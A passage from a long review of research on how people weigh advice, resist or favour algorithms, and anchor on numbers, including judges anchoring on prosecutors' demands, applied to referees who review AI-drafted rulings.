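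The evidence comes mainly from experiments that measure how much weight people give to advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again, with their first answer and an estimate that a computer had drawn at random from earlier students' answers. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, and nobody told them the correct dates.

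The article's sample question asks when the Suez Canal opened. The person first answers 1905, and the adviser says 1830. Averaging the two would give 1867 or 1868, close to the true date of 1869. But on average the students moved only 27 percent of the way towards the advice, which would make this person's final answer 1885. Of the 30 students, 28 had an average weight of advice below one half.

The participants had little reason to favour their own estimates. The advisers were students too, and their average error was 50 years, compared with the participants' 56. Yaniv calculated from the correct dates that the best weights would have averaged 0.44. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already described this pattern as egocentric discounting, or giving another person's advice less weight than one's own estimate when giving it more would improve accuracy.

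In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people moved an average of 39 percent of the way toward the advice, still less than the 50 percent that would be best if the two estimates were independent and equally accurate. The true figure may be lower, because studies that found little use of advice may have gone unpublished. The average also depends on the type of question. When people knew nothing useful about the adviser, they moved 35 percent of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55 percent on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. A referee deciding how many months a claimant deserves is closer to giving an opinion, and may not discount the draft at all.

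Discounting the advice also reduced accuracy less in Yaniv's experiment than one might expect from the gap between 0.27 and 0.44. The students got most of the benefit just by considering a second opinion, which cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Raising every weight by 0.17 would have cut it by only another 3 to 6 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

Giving advice too little weight adds more error when the adviser is much more accurate than the person advised. In the earlier example, the referee has a typical error of 4 months and the draft has a typical error of 2. If the referee gave the draft a weight of 0.27, the final figure would have a typical error of 3.0 months, compared with 1.8 at the best weight.

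In another of Yaniv's experiments, a similar weight was too high. The computer made up the advice by moving each person's own estimate 15 to 75 years earlier or later, so half of it pointed away from the truth. The advice contained no information, so the best policy would have been to ignore it. The 76 participants didn't know this and gave it an average weight of roughly 0.3. They gave somewhat less weight to the misleading half, presumably because they knew something about the dates.

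### Why people might favour their own estimates

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, since they can think of more support for their own answer. The more accurate half of the students did give advice less weight, 0.20 compared with 0.33 for the other half.

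In a further experiment with 48 people, the more accurate half also gave less weight to advice that was further from their own answers, with a weight of 0.33 for near advice and 0.17 for distant advice. Even with a lower weight, distant advice can move an answer further than near advice does. In the experiment with made-up advice, the more accurate half gave a weight of 0.31 to advice about 18 years away, which is a shift of five or six years, and 0.23 to advice about 72 years away, which is a shift of about 17 years. An experienced referee may likewise be more sceptical of a wildly wrong draft than of a slightly wrong one and still end up further from the right answer.

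Yaniv considers two other explanations less likely. An inflated opinion of oneself would not explain why the less accurate students gave more weight to the advice. A wish to appear consistent should have had little effect, because the students typed their answers in private and earned money for accuracy. But the screen showed each student's first answer next to the advice, which may have encouraged students to anchor on their first answer.

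Unlike the advice in these experiments, a draft ruling comes with reasons. If Yaniv is right, referees should discount it less than they would a bare "20 months", since they can examine the draft's reasons as well as their own.

Reputation could instead reduce a draft's influence. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form a view of an adviser, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This fits the meta-analysis, in which people gave advisers described in neutral terms hardly more weight than those described as poor. A few conspicuous mistakes could then make referees distrust a drafting tool for a long time, even if most of its drafts were good.

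Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice. But outside the laboratory, trusting too much can do serious harm, so a habit that loses people a few shekels in an experiment could still serve them well overall. This would explain why people discount advice, though an agency with accurate drafts would still be worse off when reviewers discount them.

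Finally, the weight of advice can miss part of the effect of advice. According to *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, a good adviser who largely agrees with someone hardly changes that person's estimate but makes them considerably more confident in it. Suppose a referee has 19 months in mind and the draft says 20. The referee signs 19, so the weight of advice is 0, but now feels sure enough not to recheck the payslips. People are often already overconfident, so this extra confidence can do harm even when the advice is good.

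### Algorithm aversion

The case that people resist advice seems stronger when the adviser is a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people act as business school admissions officers. They used past students' application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well each student had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

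Some participants first made 15 practice predictions about students and saw how each turned out. Others watched the model make the predictions, a third group did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, although it was more accurate. They would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. Across five such studies, 83 percent of those who practised alongside the model saw it do better than the human forecaster, and even this group chose it less often than people who had never seen its results.

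Dietvorst and colleagues think people forgive a human's errors more readily than a machine's. In the four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model every time, while seeing a human's errors lowered confidence in the human in only one study. Pride cannot fully explain the aversion to the model, because it also appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, though it seemed weaker than when the alternative was their own predictions.

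Most participants who knew nothing of the model's performance chose it, so these results do not mean that people dislike algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". The effect was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people who made forecasts for a living.

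The two sets of findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes. If so, how referees treat AI drafts will depend on which mistakes they notice. Participants in the aversion studies learned the right answer after every practice prediction, whereas a referee seldom learns how long a bar should have been. But if a draft invented a payslip, the referee could discover the mistake by checking the file.

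The model in these studies also produced a single number with no supporting argument. People may react differently to a wrong number than to a mistake in a fluent ruling, so the results may not apply to drafts by language models. The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues showed little sign of aversion, relying on an AI's estimates nearly as much as on their own.

Unlike the admissions officers, a reviewer can also accept a suggestion and change part of it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested how much this option matters. In the first study, 288 people predicted how high-school students ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They could use a model that they knew was off by an average of 17.5 points. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76 percent of those who could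 move each prediction by up to 10 points and 73 percent of those who could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions.

A second study, with 816 people, found that people needed very little control over the model's predictions to choose it more often. When they could not change the predictions, 47 percent chose the model. When they could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, 71, 71 and 68 percent did, and people used only about half to two thirds of the adjustment they were allowed.

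In both studies, people who could make changes made more accurate predictions than people who could not, because more of them used the model. Collins's reanalysis showed that the changes themselves accounted for little of the difference.

This suggests that the referee's power to change a draft, which agencies such as Nevada's present as a safeguard, may also make referees more willing to go along with the tool, even if they rarely change a draft. That is a benefit when the drafts are better than the referees' unaided judgment and a risk when they are worse.

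### Officials who follow advice that fits their beliefs

A low average weight can also come from people following some suggestions and ignoring others. The political scientists Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for following suggestions that match one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. They tested for it in three experiments using predictions of how well teachers would perform.

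In the first, members of the public saw a prediction that a teacher would do badly, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected people to follow the algorithm more, which they treated as a sign of automation bias, but found no evidence of this. The comparison shows only that people did not favour the algorithm, and they could still have relied too much on both sources.

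The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This supported the hypothesis of selective adherence.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It ran shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results when handling childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal. Officials may instead behave differently from the public in this task, or the effect in the second experiment may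 have been a fluke.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen looked for a similar pattern among 124 Dutch police officers in *Just Like I Thought* (2023). The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of them. Interviews with other officers had shown which location police would normally favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, they expected the robbers to drive off on the highway. The system recommended the favoured location to some officers and the other location to others, with or without a short explanation.

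Officers trusted the system more when it recommended the expected location. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust without an explanation was 5.26 for expected locations and 4.73 for unexpected ones. Explanations made no statistically significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, although this link only just reached significance.

Selten and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias is a bigger danger than automation bias in this kind of work. Their data support the finding about trust better than the conclusion about bias. Trust in unexpected recommendations was above the midpoint of the scale, and the analysis left out a group of officers who had received no recommendation, so it doesn't show how much the system changed officers' choices. Officers also have some reason to doubt a system that contradicts what they know about robbers,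 and that knowledge is a much better basis for judging a prediction than a stereotype about a teacher's ethnic group.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a later study of predictive policing, compared explanations given as text, pictures or a mixture of the two, with retired police officers and lay people as users. The mixture raised the officers' trust without improving their decisions, and no format led people to trust the system to an appropriate degree.

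If selective adherence is common, reviewers will correct some of a tool's mistakes and let others through. For example, a referee who suspects that seasonal workers often hide earnings might carefully check a draft that wrongly clears a seasonal worker, but approve one that wrongly accuses the worker. Over a year, this referee might change many drafts and appear independent, yet still leave the errors that match the suspicion.

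### When the reviewer has no first estimate

Most of the evidence for egocentric discounting comes from people who had written down their own answer before they saw the advice, but reviewers often receive a finished draft without having done so.

The first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* allows a rough comparison between people who saw a model's prediction before giving their own and people who didn't. Those who saw it could depart from it as much as they liked, and their answers differed from it by an average of 8.2 points, compared with 18.7 points for those who didn't. Seeing the prediction first therefore reduced the average difference by about 56 percent, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the people who saw it may have anchored on it.

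That is about twice the weight of 0.27 in Yaniv's experiment, but the order of events explains only part of the difference. The participants knew that experts had built the model, and people in the meta-analysis moved 48 percent of the way towards advisers described as good, even after giving their own estimate. The starting figure of 18.7 points may also be too high. About a third of the people who worked without the model's predictions had chosen to have the model determine their pay, so they had no financial reason to try hard.

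Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, offer more direct evidence that forming an opinion first interferes with using other people's. People who could not form their own estimate beforehand weighed others' opinions without bias and gave more accurate answers than people who could. Participants estimated the calories in foods using the opinions of several people. Averaging those opinions is a good strategy, but a referee usually has only one draft.

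Egocentric discounting is therefore a poor guide to how reviewers behave when they see the case and the draft together. It may fit Nevada's referees better, because they hear the appeals themselves. A referee who has spent an hour listening to the claimant and the employer has probably formed an opinion before the draft arrives, even without writing it down. Another official who approves the same draft from the paper file has had no chance to form an opinion first, and may follow the draft much more closely.

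## Whether a number known to be arbitrary still moves estimates

When a referee's judgment moves towards a draft, the draft may have informed the referee or only biased them, and most experiments can't tell which. Researchers can separate the two by using a number that carries no information and that people know carries none. If estimates still move, people aren't only treating the number as evidence, and a draft could sway a referee who knew it was worthless. If estimates don't move, anchoring depends largely on how informative people think a number is, and an agency could deal with excessive reliance by telling referees how good its drafts are.

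The 1974 wheel experiment doesn't settle whether a number known to be arbitrary still moves estimates. Some participants may have suspected that the wheel was rigged, as it was. Others could have trusted the wheel and still supposed that 65 was worth considering because Tversky and Kahneman had asked about it.

### The average effect and what goes into it

Schley and Weingarten pooled half a century of experiments in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results. They measure the effect with Hedges' g, which compares the gap between two groups with the spread of answers inside each group and includes a small correction for small samples:

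g ≈ (mean of high-anchor group − mean of low-anchor group) / standard deviation within the groups

The average g was 0.825, which counts as large in psychology. If referees who read the same file unaided chose bars with a standard deviation of 4 months, a g of 0.825 would mean that those who saw a high number set bars averaging 3.3 months longer than those who saw a low one. The average referee in the high group would set a longer bar than about 80 percent of the low group. Unlike the anchoring index, g is not adjusted for the distance between the anchors, so drafts of 8 and 20 months could produce the same 3.3-month difference as drafts of 2 and 60.

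About 94 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.765 to 0.884, applies only to the average effect, and the next experiment could easily fall far outside it. Schley and Weingarten also found extensive publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, but the effect stayed large after they corrected for it. An earlier version of the work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, described the reduction from this correction as small.

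The pooled studies used numbers that researchers presumed to be arbitrary, but participants may have seen them differently. The effect was smaller or absent when the number came from a random source, measured a different dimension from the question, or was merely present nearby, and when participants had incentives or help against the bias. The result for random numbers favours the inference account, but it rests on comparing different studies, and those with random numbers may also have used different questions and participants.

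Large replications confirm that anchoring exists, but the anchors in the best-known one were informative. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated studies of 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated, including anchoring, which they tested with four questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman. In the original procedure, people first judged whether the answer was above or below the anchor. In the replication, they read a true statement instead. Some read that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants, and others read that it had fewer than 5 million. The average estimate was 1.0 million after the low figure and 3.0 million after the high one. Chicago has about 2.7 million inhabitants, so people who treated the high anchor as a hint had good reason to, and it brought their estimates close to the true figure.

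Another of the ten effects is easier to recognise as inference. In a 1985 study by Schwarz and colleagues, people ticked a box to show how much television they watched each day. For some, the boxes ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", while for others the lowest box covered everything up to two and a half hours. Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours, because they took the boxes as a guide to what was normal. A form that offers referees bars of 4, 8 or 12 months would give them a similar guide, even if the official who designed it picked the numbers casually.

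### Numbers that nobody offers as an answer

A case file contains many numbers besides the one in the draft, such as the claim number and the claimant's postcode. In 2008 the psychologists Critcher and Gilovich reported that numbers like these can also anchor judgments. In one example, people were willing to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17.

Later attempts to find the effect failed. FORRT's replication database lists two under *Incidental environmental anchors*. In one, a large project called Many Labs 2, the number shifted sales estimates by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original study, and the smaller shift could be due to chance. Shanks and colleagues (2020) ran three further studies, reported in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, and found no reliable effect, although standard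 anchoring questions did shift estimates.

A referee is therefore unlikely to set a longer bar because the claim number ends in 97. But these failures don't decide between the rival accounts of anchoring. Someone who reads "Studio 97" has no reason to think the number is relevant to the price of dinner, and also never considers whether dinner might cost $97. Insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility both require a person to consider the number as a possible answer, so they also predict no effect here.

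### Prices and dice

Experiments on prices come closer to a decisive test, because participants consider a meaningless number as a possible answer. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had business students say whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, then state the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered two to three times as much as those in the bottom fifth.

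*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early studies. Non-random anchors had more influence than random ones, as the inference account would predict.

Anchors also influenced sellers less than buyers. Li and colleagues had expected this because Simonson and Drolet argued that sellers look to the market price, while buyers consider how much they like the product. If that is right, a referee who can look up the usual standard for similar cases may be less influenced by an anchor than one who must judge what the claimant deserves. No experiment in the collection tested this on officials.

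Li and colleagues counted social security digits as random, but people may not treat them that way. When Chapman and Johnson asked participants in 1999, after an experiment with the same kind of anchor, about a third said they had found the digits informative. These participants' answers were less closely related to the digits than everyone else's were, which is evidence against mistaken inference as the explanation for the effect.

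A price set by dice is harder to mistake for a hint about value. In an Amsterdam laboratory, 316 people each rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, so that a six and a four made €6.40. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. The half with higher rolls asked for €6.07 on average and the half with lower rolls €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis had also used dice in 2012 and found no effect on sellers or buyers.

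These results suggest that a number has to seem informative before it changes what people think something is worth, but a later experiment complicates that conclusion. In *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, Ioannidis (2023) gave online participants different amounts of information about how the anchor had been chosen. Anchoring was stronger among those who knew more, even though they had less reason to think the number meant anything. Perhaps the longer explanation drew more attention to the number. An agency can't assume that explaining where a figure came from will weaken its influence.

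### Advice that people know to be useless

A referee has to estimate something uncertain, whereas someone selling a bottle of wine can consult their own taste. Two sets of experiments on advice are closer to the referee's position, and in both, worthless numbers affected people's estimates.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, suspected that people make too much use of poor advice because it acts as an anchor, contrary to the belief that people generally make too little use of advice. In their experiments, people adjusted their estimates towards advice even when the researchers had introduced it as useless. The shift remained after the researchers allowed for how far people had used the advice on purpose. The part of the shift that they attributed to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice.

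Useless advice deserves a weight of 0, so a systematic shift towards it is an error whatever the average weight. In the pooled results of Bailey and colleagues, people gave poor advisers about two thirds as much weight as good ones, which also suggests that they distinguish good advice from bad, but not sharply enough. They can therefore underuse a good draft and overuse a bad one, and evidence for one error doesn't count against the other.

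In four experiments, Hütter and Fiedler (2019, *Advice taking under uncertainty*) presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the arbitrary anchor less weight, but it still had a systematic effect on their final judgments. How far they moved was related to their confidence only when the number was presented as advice, which suggests that they did not regard the arbitrary anchor as informative. This helps answer the objection that people may doubt an experimenter who calls a number useless and then shows it to them.

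The difference between the two conditions shows roughly how much inference contributes. Suppose a referee would move from 12 months to 17 after reading a draft of 20 for the claimant's own case. If a clerk then reveals that the draft belongs to someone else's file, the referee should return to 12. The experiments on advice suggest that the referee would go most or part of the way back and sign for slightly more than 12, because most, but not all, of the draft's influence came from what it seemed to indicate about the case.

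The size of the effect of a number known to be arbitrary is uncertain. The dice experiments found almost no effect on the price of wine, but the well-known experiment in which judges threw dice before choosing a sentence suggests there is one. On balance, the evidence suggests that the inference account explains much of anchoring, but not all of it. The unexplained part matters most to an agency when a referee has already read a draft that turns out to be defective. Telling the referee to disregard the draft may not be enough, so a second referee who has never seen it would be a safer choice.

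### Choosing reviewers who resist anchors

A large average effect does not show whether some people can ignore worthless numbers better than others. If some can, an agency might test its applicants and hire those who do. But if a draft added three months to every referee's bar, anchoring would be strong and there would be no resistant referees to hire.

A useful test of susceptibility to anchoring has to give each person roughly similar scores on different questions. Röseler and colleagues checked this in their 2024 analysis of 41 studies with 9,825 participants. They used up to four methods to score how far each person stayed from the anchor on each question, then calculated how closely the scores on different questions agreed. The average correlation was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Only 33 of the 146 correlations were above 0.3, a common minimum for this purpose.

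With six questions, the median in the studies, a correlation of 0.13 gives a reliability of about 0.46. An applicant who scored well above average would keep less than half of that lead on a second test of the same kind. Adding questions makes a test more reliable, but reaching the usual standard of 0.7 would take about 17.

A consistent score may still measure something other than susceptibility to anchoring. Suppose that every draft in the test proposes a bar that is too long. Applicants who favour long bars anyway will finish close to the drafts and score as easily anchored, although the drafts had no effect on them. In most of the studies with consistent scores, Röseler and colleagues found that people who appeared susceptible had simply given higher estimates.

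Weight of advice gives consistent scores, so an agency could use it to identify referees who tend to move towards other people's figures. But referees can also score low because they anchor on their own first estimate, so hiring for low scores would bring in some who ignore correct drafts.

Röseler and colleagues consider several reasons for the low correlations. Anchoring may affect everyone to a similar degree, a person's susceptibility may change quickly, or there may be no such trait. They had no data from experts, so trained referees could differ from one another in ways that students answering questions about rivers do not. An agency could test its applicants by giving them real files with drafts attached, some wrong in each direction, and counting the errors they correct and the sound drafts they make worse. This would measure the work itself, but each applicant would have to review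 many files before their score was reliable.

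## Judges and the sentences that prosecutors demand

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public, answering questions about rivers, landmarks and prices. Criminal sentencing is closer to what a referee does with a draft. A judge has legal training and a full case file, hears the prosecutor propose a sentence, and must then decide independently. If anything, a judge should find it easier to depart from a demand than a referee does from a draft, because the judge has reason to be wary of a prosecutor who openly represents one side, and because a demand is not a finished text that the judge could simply sign.

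Judges also disagree about how severely to punish a crime, so the sentence a prosecutor demands can influence them. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews the research on courtroom anchoring, including several of Englich's own experiments. Experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file chose anything from acquittal to 15 months in prison. For a rape case, their decisions ranged from acquittal to five and a half years.

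### A demand from a computer science student

In 2001 Englich and Mussweiler gave the rape case to trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. A first-year computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 34 months or 12. Mussweiler and colleagues report that judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. Law students were influenced to a similar degree. The demands were 22 months apart, so the judges' anchoring index is about 8/22, or 0.36, the same as for the wheel of fortune. If referees responded to drafts as strongly, a draft of 20 months would produce bars about 4 months longer than a draft of 8 months.

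*Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) says the judges with 15 years' experience in this well-known result took part in the original paper's third study. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, reports that this study had only 16 participants and that its two groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations. With so few judges, the confidence interval includes zero. The original paper's other two studies, with 19 and 44 participants, found differences of 1.58 and 0.58 standard deviations in the same direction. An effect of some kind is therefore likely, but 8 months is only a rough estimate of its size.

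### Demands set by chance

Judges may have assumed that even a student playing a prosecutor had picked a sensible number. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, went further by using numbers with no legal standing. The table takes its descriptions of the experiments from Englich, and its sample sizes and effects from Bystranowski and colleagues.

| Source of the number | Participants | People | Difference between groups (standard deviations) |
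|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist asks if the sentence will be above or below one year, or three years | Legal professionals | 42 | 0.83 |
| A prosecutor's demand of three or nine months, described as random | Judges and prosecutors | 39 | 0.71 |
| A demand of three or nine months that participants set by throwing dice | Junior lawyers | 52 | 0.80 |

The participants in the dice experiment were junior lawyers with their first experience of criminal courts, although people often describe it as an experiment on judges. The judges and prosecutors, who averaged 13 years of experience, took part in the experiment in which researchers described the demand as random. At most 39 sitting judges therefore made a decision after seeing such a demand.

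In both of those experiments, participants read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. In the dice experiment, the researchers had loaded the dice to give a three or a nine, and each participant wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. Participants then said whether the demand was too high, too low or just right, and chose a sentence. Afterwards, 79 percent said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, but the rest may have thought it relevant even though they had thrown the dice themselves.

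The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* puts the effect of the journalist's question at 32 percent more time in prison. A later experiment on a similar shoplifting case helps estimate the effect of the dice in months. In *Moody experts* (2009), Englich and Soder gave the case to junior lawyers and to students of subjects other than law. After reading it, participants described a happy or sad event from their own lives, which put them in a matching mood. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months, with no mention of chance. Sad lawyers gave average sentences of 4.9 months after the low demand and 7.4 after the high one, while happy lawyers gave 5.4 and 8.6. The gap was about half the six-month difference between the demands. If sentences in the dice experiment varied about as much as these did, its effect of 0.80 standard deviations would amount to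 roughly two months.

The lawyers in *Moody experts* felt more certain of their sentences than the other students did, but they were no better at resisting the demand. Only the happy students without legal training showed no anchoring. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* also reports that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. However, samples of 39 to 52 people could easily miss a moderate benefit of experience, so these studies are stronger evidence that experience does not make people immune to anchoring than that it gives no protection at all.

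The 2006 experiments appear to have no published direct replication and no published challenge to their data. *Moody experts* comes closest to a replication, but Englich ran it too, and its sentencing demands were not random. According to FORRT, one of the failed replications of subliminal anchoring was of a paper by Mussweiler and Englich, which is a reason to want an independent replication of the dice experiment.

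A more specific doubt concerns asking judges whether the demand was too high or too low. In two studies with 184 people, reported in *Anchoring Revisited*, Grau and Bohner found that participants thought of facts that fitted their own answer to such a question rather than the anchor. A judge who has just called nine months "too low" may go above it to be consistent. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that no court makes judges answer this question, and that the effect can disappear when it is left out. Their example is an experiment by Englich in which a spectator shouted "Give him five years" or "Set him free". Bystranowski and colleagues list two results for that experiment, 0.92 and 0.16, which fits this account.

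The objection matters less for drafts than for courtrooms, because a reviewer who has to approve or change a draft that proposes a 20-month sentence can hardly avoid asking whether that is too long.

### Judges who award money

American researchers have mostly studied damages, the money a court orders one party to pay another. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five cognitive illusions, according to a passage quoted by Above the Law, a legal news site. To test anchoring, they told some of the judges that the defendant had asked the court to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000. The request had no merit and gave no information about the plaintiff's injuries. Even so, The Law Project reports that these judges awarded 29 percent less than judges who had not read about it. The gap between the usual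 award and $75,000 is smaller than the award itself, so these judges had moved at least 29 percent of the way to $75,000. Bystranowski and colleagues put the effect at 0.42 standard deviations, based on answers from 116 judges.

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, extended this work to more than 600 trial judges in three countries, and found that numbers can influence judges without anyone proposing an outcome:

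- Judges who set sentences in months gave shorter ones than judges who set them in years.
- Judges who knew of a legal cap on damages awarded more than judges who did not. The effect was 0.46 standard deviations for Canadian judges and 0.95 for American ones.
- The sentence for a crime depended on which other case the judge had sentenced before it.
- Judges' awards shifted when the plaintiff mentioned an award from a court television show. This effect was weaker, at 0.33 and 0.14 standard deviations in two comparisons, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

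An agency could produce the first two effects by accident. A form that asks for the length of a bar in weeks, or prints the legal maximum next to the box, might change the result before a referee has read any draft. Because case order also has an effect, the last file a referee decided could still anchor the next decision even if the agency took drafts away.

Some numbers may help, though. In *From Meaning to Money*, mock jurors who received meaningful numbers chose awards that better matched their own sense of how much the plaintiff had suffered. People can be sure that an injury is serious without knowing how much money to award for it. A new referee may be equally unsure what a moderate bar is, and a sensible draft could help with that even if it also anchors the referee's judgment.

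### The pooled evidence

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 experiments with 8,549 participants, including 2,177 legal professionals, among whom they counted 244 law students. The judgments of people who saw an anchor differed from those of people who saw none by 0.58 standard deviations, and judgments made after high and low anchors differed by 0.91. Some studies with weak results seemed to have gone unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the two figures to 0.40 and 0.62, though such corrections are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. If referees' unaided bars had a standard deviation of 4 months, the corrected figure of 0.62 would mean a difference of about 2.5 months between high and low anchors.

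The researchers also looked for conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect. The figures in the table are again standard deviations, before any correction.

| | Anchor against no anchor | High anchor against low |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant or inadmissible number | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Number supplied by one of the parties | 0.57 | 1.08 |
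| Plaintiff's demand for damages | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Prosecutor's demand | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Case description up to 1,000 words | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Longer written description | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio or video recording | 1.10 | 0.87 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Professionals anchored slightly less than lay people in both columns, which suggests that legal training reduces anchoring a little, though most of the effect clearly remains.

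On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers behind the 2015 study argue that well-crafted sentencing guidelines can contain the influence of irrelevant anchors. A guideline that rules out extreme sentences does limit how far an anchor can shift a sentence. But the meta-analysis found no consistent reduction in anchoring when participants had to choose within fixed limits, and legal caps on damages were among the strongest anchors. An anchor can therefore still affect where a sentence falls within the permitted range.

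Irrelevant numbers had a clear effect on average, which supports the earlier conclusion that people do not treat anchors only as evidence. Few experiments have varied relevance directly, and researchers differ on how to interpret those in a 2015 paper by Glöckner and Englich. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite the paper as showing that clearly irrelevant demands produced no anchoring. For one of its experiments, Bystranowski and colleagues calculate an effect of 0.74 for irrelevant anchors and 1.49 for relevant ones. The experiments were small enough that they could have missed a real effect, so it is safer to conclude that irrelevant demands produced less anchoring than that they produced none.

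### When both sides make a demand

A judge in a real case usually hears more than one proposed sentence. In German criminal trials, the prosecution makes its proposal before the defence does. Englich argued that this order harms defendants and suggested that they might be better off if the defence spoke first.

Imhoff and Nickolaus tested whether the order of the closing speeches affects the sentence. They gave 475 law students police, medical and witness reports on a manslaughter case in which a man had struck his partner's lover over the head with a bottle. Each student read both sides' closing speeches, in one order or the other, and then chose a prison term. The researchers did not ask the students whether the demands were too high or too low. They had registered in advance which pattern of results would support each theory. The table gives the average sentences in months.

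| Prosecution demands | Defence proposes | Sentence if prosecution speaks first | Sentence if defence speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Sentences rose by 13 to 15 months when the prosecution asked for 48 months more, and fell by 17 or 18 months when the defence then asked for 48 months less. Each side moved the sentence by roughly a third of the change in its demand, and the order of the demands made no detectable difference.

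This does not fully refute Englich's argument, part of which concerns defence lawyers. She reports that they shift their own proposals towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. The manslaughter study could not test this effect, because the researchers had fixed the defence's proposals in advance. Speaking first could therefore still help prosecutors indirectly.

Sentences also varied more when the demands were further apart. Their standard deviation was 14 or 21 months, depending on the order, when the demands were 30 months apart, and 31 or 28 months when they were 126 months apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, rather than choosing a sentence in between. The wider gap may also have increased the spread by making students less sure what sentence was appropriate. Either way, an agency that gave each referee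 two opposing drafts for balance might get fair averages but treat individual claimants quite unequally.

The study has the largest sample in this section after the 2015 study, and its case file is unusually realistic. However, as Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge, it can't separate anchoring from reasonable use of advice. Both demands came from lawyers who knew the case, and a sentence between the two may be acceptable to both sides. A student who gave weight to each was roughly following the formula for combining estimates.

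### From written cases to real courts

All these experiments used hypothetical cases, and the participants knew that nobody would go to prison. Imhoff and Nickolaus think this probably led people to read less carefully and rely more on the numbers. If so, the effect would be smaller in court. A real judge may also spend days on a case and face an appeal. But more detail alone doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Longer case descriptions reduced it only slightly in the meta-analysis, and recordings of mock trials did not reduce it consistently.

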